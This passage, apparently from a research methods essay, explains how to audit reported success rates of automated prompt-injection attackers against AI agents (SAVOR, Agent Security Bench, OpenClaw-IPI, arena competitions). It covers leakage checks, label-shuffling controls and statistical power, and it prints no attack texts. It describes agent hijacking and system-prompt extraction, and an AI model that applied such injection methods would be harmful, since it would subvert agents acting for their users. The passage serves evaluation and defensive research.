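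- **The victim or its software crashes.** For a claim about the strength of an attack, this is a failed attack, as in the work by Hou and colleagues. The team also publishes the number of crashes.
- **The judge returns no verdict.** The team scores the saved log again without rerunning the victim. If there is still no verdict, the case counts in the same way as a crash.

Counting crashed runs as failed attacks can understate an attack's success rate. This is cautious when the claim is that an attack works, but it can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose defences X and Y each face 200 attacks. Against X, 84 succeed and none crash. Against Y, 80 succeed and 20 crash. Y looks safer if crashes count as failures, because its attack success rate is 40% and X's is 42%. If the team drops the crashed runs, Y's rate becomes 80 out of 180, or 44%, and X looks safer. If every crashed run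 would have succeeded, Y's true rate is 50%.

The team should publish the full range, 40% to 50%, and base any claim that Y is secure on the upper end. It can narrow the range by rerunning crashed cases, but only where the log shows that the fault occurred before the victim received the planted text. The same rule must apply to every attack and defence in the comparison.

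## Auditing a finished result

The seven checks below are for someone auditing a published success rate who did not watch the experiment but usually has the paper, the code and perhaps the logs. The first four need only saved files and the attacker's own models, and the last needs the most victim runs. Each check covers only some of the routes by which test results can reach an attacker, so passing one doesn't prove that nothing leaked. The checks assume a frozen attacker. For a streaming or online attacker, the auditor has to allow any feedback declared in the attacker's published statement.

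### Checks that need no victim runs

The first check is to trace what the generator read. For one test case, the auditor collects everything that went into the attack text, including the full prompt, the memory entries and every file the program opened. The auditor then traces each test result forward to every program or person that read it. Hou and colleagues list the readers of each result among the records needed to verify a count of victim runs, and warn that the counts alone cannot show where results went.

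An evaluator can make tracing easier by adding a unique random string to each test log. If that string later appears in a prompt or in the memory, part of the log got there too. Test results may still have leaked even if the trace is clean. A model may have paraphrased a result, the file log may have missed a read, or a researcher may have reworded a prompt after looking at the failures.

The second check should look for both exact and near-copies of the test cases in everything used earlier. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, audits its own data by looking for shared runs of 7 and 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) and by using a language model to compare meaning. For AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, few texts shared a 13-token run with the training data, but about 15% had a close paraphrase there. A search for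 shared wording alone would have missed most of these paraphrases.

The amount of overlap does not show how much the overlap raised the score. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition in which roughly 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes differing by only one word. The auditor should also compare the tools, goals and templates behind the cases, because cases can share these even when their wording differs.

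The third check is whether the memory changed during the test. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. The auditor compares the memory's hash before the first test case with its hash after the last. If they differ, something wrote to the file, although it may only have updated a date. If they match, the file could still have changed and been restored, so it is better to record a hash after every case. Matching hashes also don't rule out test results stored elsewhere, such as in a long conversation, or results that entered the memory before the first hash. The prompts, settings and code need hashes too. An outsider cannot hash a model that runs on its provider's servers, so the best record is its exact version and the date.

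The fourth check is to move all test results off the machine, restore the frozen memory and generate the attacks again. If the program crashes or writes different attacks, it may have been reading the results. But language models do not always produce the same text twice, even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. The auditor should also run the generation twice with the results in place, to learn how much the attacks vary when nothing has changed. This check cannot detect test results that were already in the memory or the prompts.

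### Shuffling the outcome labels

The fifth check is to scramble the results that the attacker learns from and see whether its advantage disappears. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control on LeakGauge, which detects attempts to make a model reveal hidden text such as its system prompt. LeakGauge adds a short sentence about disclosure to the end of the input and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score.

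For the control, they shuffled the labels among the inputs, retrained the network in the same way and tested it again. They did this for 11 models, two types of added sentence, two kinds of hidden text and four test sets, one of which had both new attacks and new hidden text. They measured AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the true labels, the better type of sentence scored at least 0.944 in every setting. With shuffled labels, all the scores were between 0.50 and 0.53.

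Zhang and colleagues conclude that the original scores do not come from memorised samples or a contaminated evaluation. The shuffled-label control supports the claim about memorisation better than the claim about contamination. If a test input also appeared in the training set, and the shuffle gave the two copies unrelated labels, memorising one would not help with the other, and the score would fall to chance despite the overlap. The network also has fewer than 500 parameters, too few to memorise random labels for the 12,787 samples in the system prompt training set. Its score would therefore probably have stayed near chance even if every test input had been in training. Their separation of attacks and hidden texts into seen and unseen groups is better evidence against overlap.

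They also replaced the added sentence with an unrelated one about a weekend trip and retrained the network with the true labels. On the hardest test set, the AUROC fell by 0.178 on average but stayed between 0.64 and 0.83. So part of the signal does not depend on the sentence's meaning, which the test with shuffled labels could not have shown.

The same idea works for an attack generator, with some changes. A capable model can often write a working attack without any practice, so its success rate does not fall to a known chance level when its training is useless. The auditor therefore needs three versions of the attacker: one with no memory, one with a memory learned from shuffled results, and the original. If the original learned from its training results, it should beat the other two, which should do about equally well.

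The shuffle has to cover every form in which a result appears, so each trajectory has to move with its label or be left out. The validation results also need shuffling, or the program can still use real results to pick the best of several useless candidates.

For SAVOR on Agent Security Bench, the auditor could reuse the 1,600 recorded training runs. The new guidance from each shuffle would need about 800 victim runs, with about 600 for validation and 200 for testing. Several shuffles are better than one because a single random assignment can resemble the real one by chance.

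This check would also show how much of SAVOR's lead over the fixed attack comes from practice, which is a separate question from leakage. SAVOR leads by an average of 23.1 points on that benchmark, but it differs from the fixed attack both in having a memory and in writing a new text for each case. None of the published ablations runs the generator without learned guidance, so the contribution of practice is unclear.

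If the attacker keeps its advantage after the shuffle, the advantage did not come from the outcomes of its training attacks. It may come from leaked test results or from something harmless, such as useful descriptions of tools in the memory. If the advantage disappears, the attacker learned from its training results, although test results could have helped too. The shuffle also cannot show whether a team ran five attacks and published only the best one.

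### Changing the order of the cases

The sixth check is to reorder the test cases and generate the attacks again. A frozen attacker should write the same text for a case wherever it appears in the order, apart from the usual variation between replays. The auditor can compare the texts before running the victim.

Comparing the success rates of early and late cases is much less sensitive, though it can also expose a faulty reset of the victim. With 200 cases, only a difference of about 20 points or more between the two halves is likely to show up. Neither comparison can detect leakage that affects every case equally, such as leakage through a prompt that a researcher tuned on the whole test set.

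### How many untouched cases a rerun needs

The most convincing check is to run the finished attack on cases that nobody involved in developing it has seen. This covers every route by which test results could have influenced the attack, including choices that people made by hand, but it needs far more cases than most benchmarks have.

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a gap $d$ between two attacks with success rates near $p$, and runs each attack on its own set of $n$ independent cases. The usual standard is 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size) with a two-sided 5% test (a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none). This requires about

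$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Reliably detecting a 5-point gap near 50% takes about 1,570 cases per attack, or 3,140 victim runs for two attacks. With 200 cases per attack, the smallest gap the auditor can reliably detect is about 14 points, and with 60 it is about 26. If each tool supplies five cases and outcomes within a tool have a correlation of 0.2, the number of cases needed per attack rises from 1,570 to about 2,830.

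Running both attacks on the same cases usually reduces these numbers, because some cases are easy for both attacks and some are hard for both. Only the cases where exactly one attack succeeds help to distinguish them. If $D$ is the share of such cases, the number of cases needed is about

$$n_{\text{paired}}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(D-d^2)}{d^2}.$$

| Share of cases where only one attack succeeds | Cases needed to detect a 5-point gap | Gap detectable with 200 cases |
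|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated outcomes) | 1,560 | 14 points |
| 27% | 840 | 10 points |
| 10% | 310 | 6 points |

The 27% in the middle row comes from a comparison of two defences, to which the same formula applies. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Agent Security Bench, the fixed attack succeeded on 51.0% of cases under one defence, 49.0% under the other and 36.5% under both, so it succeeded under exactly one defence on 27% of cases. At that level of disagreement, an auditor needs 840 cases, each run under both defences, to detect a 5-point gap between them. That is 1,680 runs, and an unpaired test would need a little under twice as many.

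Pairing runs with and without an attack can also show what the attack adds to the victim's ordinary behaviour. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a terminal, runs every task without an attack and with each compatible attack. This identifies agents that would have taken the harmful action anyway. It runs each combination only once, so a difference on a single task may be due to chance.

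An auditor checking whether an attack does worse on new cases than on the published ones cannot pair the results, because the two sets contain different cases. The size of the original test therefore limits how small a drop the auditor can detect. If the published rate comes from 200 cases, the auditor cannot reliably detect a drop of less than about 10 percentage points, however many new cases there are.

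The new cases may also be harder. The auditor can check this by running the fixed attack, which was not tuned on either set, on both. If the learned attack's success rate falls by ten points on the new cases and the fixed attack's falls by two, the difference of eight points is a better estimate of how much leakage or overfitting added to the original result. This estimate is less precise than the ten-point fall because it depends on four measured rates instead of two.

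### The audit applied to SAVOR

SAVOR uses disjoint tools, a frozen memory and a single victim run per case, and it states its access rules. Together these address most of what the first six checks cover. The program that builds the Agent Security Bench split also verifies that no attacker tool appears in more than one set. Hou and colleagues set every model to temperature zero, which makes the attacks easier to replay.

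Outsiders cannot yet confirm all of this. Hou and colleagues plan to publish the test harness, the benchmark definitions, the rules for judging success and excerpts from the prompts. They will give the runnable prompts, strategy memories, generation logs and attack texts only to verified researchers. This precaution is reasonable because those files could help a real attacker, but it means that only people with access can do the tracing, hashing and replaying. Publishing a hash of the frozen memory alongside the scores would let those researchers confirm that they have the right file, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

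**How certain the leads are.** The paper gives no confidence intervals for SAVOR's single-run leads, but it contains enough to calculate rough ones. For each method, it reports the success rates under two defences, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the share of cases $q$ on which the method succeeded under both. If the $n$ cases are independent, the variance of the method's average success rate is

$$\frac{p_1+p_2+2q-(p_1+p_2)^2}{4n}.$$

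Adding the variances for SAVOR and its strongest competitor gives these intervals:

| Benchmark and victim | Strongest competitor | SAVOR's lead | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | A-Mem | 11.8 points | 5 to 19 |
| Agent Security Bench, Qwen3.5-Flash | MARS | 5.5 points | −2 to 13 |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-5.4-mini | RedAgent | 3.2 points | −6 to 12 |
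| OpenClaw-IPI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MARS | 7.5 points | −3 to 18 |
| OpenClaw-IPI, Qwen3.5-Flash | AutoHijacker | 7.5 points | −8 to 23 |
| OpenClaw-IPI, GPT-5.4-mini | A-Mem | 2.5 points | −12 to 17 |

Only the largest lead is clearly above zero. The intervals don't account for all the methods running on the same cases, which would probably narrow them, or for the similarity between cases that share a tool or goal, which would widen them. Hou and colleagues could publish each method's result on each case, without any attack texts, so that anyone could do the paired calculation with no new victim runs.

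The six results together are stronger evidence than most of them are alone. SAVOR came first in all six, even though each row compares it with the best of seven competitors, which favours the competitor. The results are not independent, because each benchmark uses the same cases for all three victims, but a method that was merely typical of the group would be unlikely to win all six.

SAVOR's later training rounds give some idea of how much another run might differ. From one round to the next on Agent Security Bench, 21–25% of the matched training cases changed outcome, but the changes largely cancelled out and the overall success rate stayed between 74.1% and 76.9%. If two equally good memories disagreed on 23% of the 200 test cases, their scores under one defence would typically differ by about 3.4 percentage points by chance alone. On OpenClaw-IPI, where 25–34% of cases changed, the typical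 difference on 60 test cases would be about 7 points. Repeating the whole experiment several times would measure this variation properly, and Hou and colleagues list that as future work.

**Reuse of the validation cases.** Auditing validation reuse matters less for the reported scores than it sounds. A strategy that fits the validation cases too closely should do worse on the test cases, so the test score already reflects any overfitting. This reasoning does not extend to claims about new user tasks on OpenClaw-IPI. Whether a better selection method would have produced a stronger attack remains unknown.

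The main results table is captioned as iteration-1 results, which suggests that every method had one round of training. That is accurate for SAVOR, but the scores for A-Mem, AgentVigil, AutoHijacker and MARS come from round 5, according to both the experiment description and the appendix.

The extra training would usually favour the competitors. But if one of them did better after its first round than after its fifth, reporting the fifth would overstate SAVOR's lead. The ledger counts test runs for all five rounds of each of these methods, so the scores needed to check this should already exist.

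**When the team chose round 1.** Hou and colleagues say that they fixed the round-1 memory before its official test and that results from later rounds never changed the method. The test program also stops if the round-1 memory is missing. None of this shows that they chose to report round 1 before seeing how all five rounds scored. The paper gives success rates by round only for the training cases, so readers cannot see the later rounds' results from the 800 test runs.

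If all five rounds were equally good and the team had picked the highest-scoring one for a single setting, SAVOR's score there would be too high by about 2 points on Agent Security Bench and 3 on OpenClaw-IPI. These estimates assume a correlation of 0.4 between rounds and use the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team reported the same round in all six settings, which would make the average error smaller. Picking the round this way could therefore explain SAVOR's narrowest leads but not its lead of 11.8 points. There is no evidence that the team did this, and a dated plan or the five test scores would show whether it did.

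### Who can keep a test private

An auditor who wants unused test cases needs someone to withhold them from attackers. Competition organisers, government institutes and AI developers all do this to some extent, but they differ in what they keep private and how much feedback they give attackers.

The competition that Lambda describes illustrates what private cases can reveal. Lambda, which sells computing for AI, ran it with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the 22 teams built an attacker and a defender on the same open model. The teams competed in about 94,000 contests on ten public scenarios, then in 17,585 contests on 21 private ones. Two teams moved by 13 or more places between the two rankings, one down and one up. The team that fell had built an attacker that recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised routine for it, while the team that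 rose had used a general set of methods. This fits the idea that the team that fell had overfitted to the public scenarios, although the explanation came after the results and rests on two teams.

The private scenarios were new to the teams, but the attackers could see the full history of a contest and adapt in every round. The organisers had also kept only scenarios that separated strong agents from weak ones. This improves the ranking, but the success rates do not estimate how often attacks work on a typical agent.

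The security company Gray Swan runs the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which keeps attack texts private but not scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. They saw the agent's response after each attempt and could keep trying before submitting one for a verdict. They made about four attempts per submission. The organisers hid the models' names, but participants could still reuse what had worked on one model against another.

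Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates are not comparable with SAVOR's because they are percentages of attempts rather than cases. For example, a scenario that one person broke on the hundredth try counts as one success and 99 failures.

The organisers published the scenarios and testing software but withheld most of the successful attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received all of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also assembled 2,679 successful attacks into a private benchmark, which they offer to run on request. The benchmark's attacks are fixed and were developed on other models, so it will miss any weakness in a new model that only an adaptive attacker would find. If a developer has trained on the attacks it received, any of them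 that are also in the benchmark are no longer new to its model. The organisers plan to write new scenarios for each competition, which avoids this problem in later rounds.

In CAISI's study of agent hijacking, the same two institutes developed the attacks and controlled the held-out user tasks, so outsiders depend on the institutes' account of how they kept the two separate. CAISI and UK staff also helped write the arena paper, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were under attack. Such cooperation gives institutes access to data that outsiders cannot get, but it is not an independent audit.

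Most readers will encounter private test results in developers' own reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, says that the arena ran repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026. It lists the partners as the UK institute, several large developers and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a newer name for CAISI. It also describes the organisers, the schedule and the kinds of harm tested, while the rules on feedback and data sharing are in the paper by Dziemian and colleagues.

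A model report or system card that quotes an arena score should state which round the score comes from, how many attempts it covers and what feedback the attackers had. It should also state whether the developer had received attacks from earlier rounds before it finished training the model. Without this, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects general robustness or training on similar attacks.

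Auditors cannot search private cases for overlaps. The holder can reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the case file before the test, running the overlap search itself, and releasing the cases once they are no longer in use.

### Checklist for authors and reviewers

**Authors, before the first test case**

- Write down the attacker type, the number of attempts, the held-out unit and the rule for success.
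- Record which attack, round and judge will produce the main figure, with a date that others can verify.
- Calculate the smallest gap that the test set can detect.
- Save hashes of the memory, prompts, settings, code and case files.
- Search for exact copies, close paraphrases and shared tools, goals or templates.
- Put a unique marker in every test log.

**Authors, with the published score**

- List every attack, prompt and checkpoint that anyone ran on the test cases.
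- Give the victim runs for training, validation and test, and say who or what read the results.
- Publish the outcome of each case for each method, with labels for the tool or goal it belongs to.
- Report crashes, missing verdicts and failed generations separately.
- Give an interval for each gap as well as for each success rate.
- State the training round behind every score, including those of competing methods.

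**Reviewers**

- Pick a few test attacks and ask for everything that went into them.
- Check that the memory's hash is the same before and after the test.
- Ask for a replay without result logs and another with the cases in a new order.
- Ask how well the attacker does with no memory and with shuffled training results.
- Compare the lead with the smallest detectable gap, and treat anything below it as unresolved.
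- If the claim matters enough, ask someone outside the team to run the attack on new cases.
- For a privately held test, ask who has seen the cases, who has received past attacks and what feedback the attackers had.
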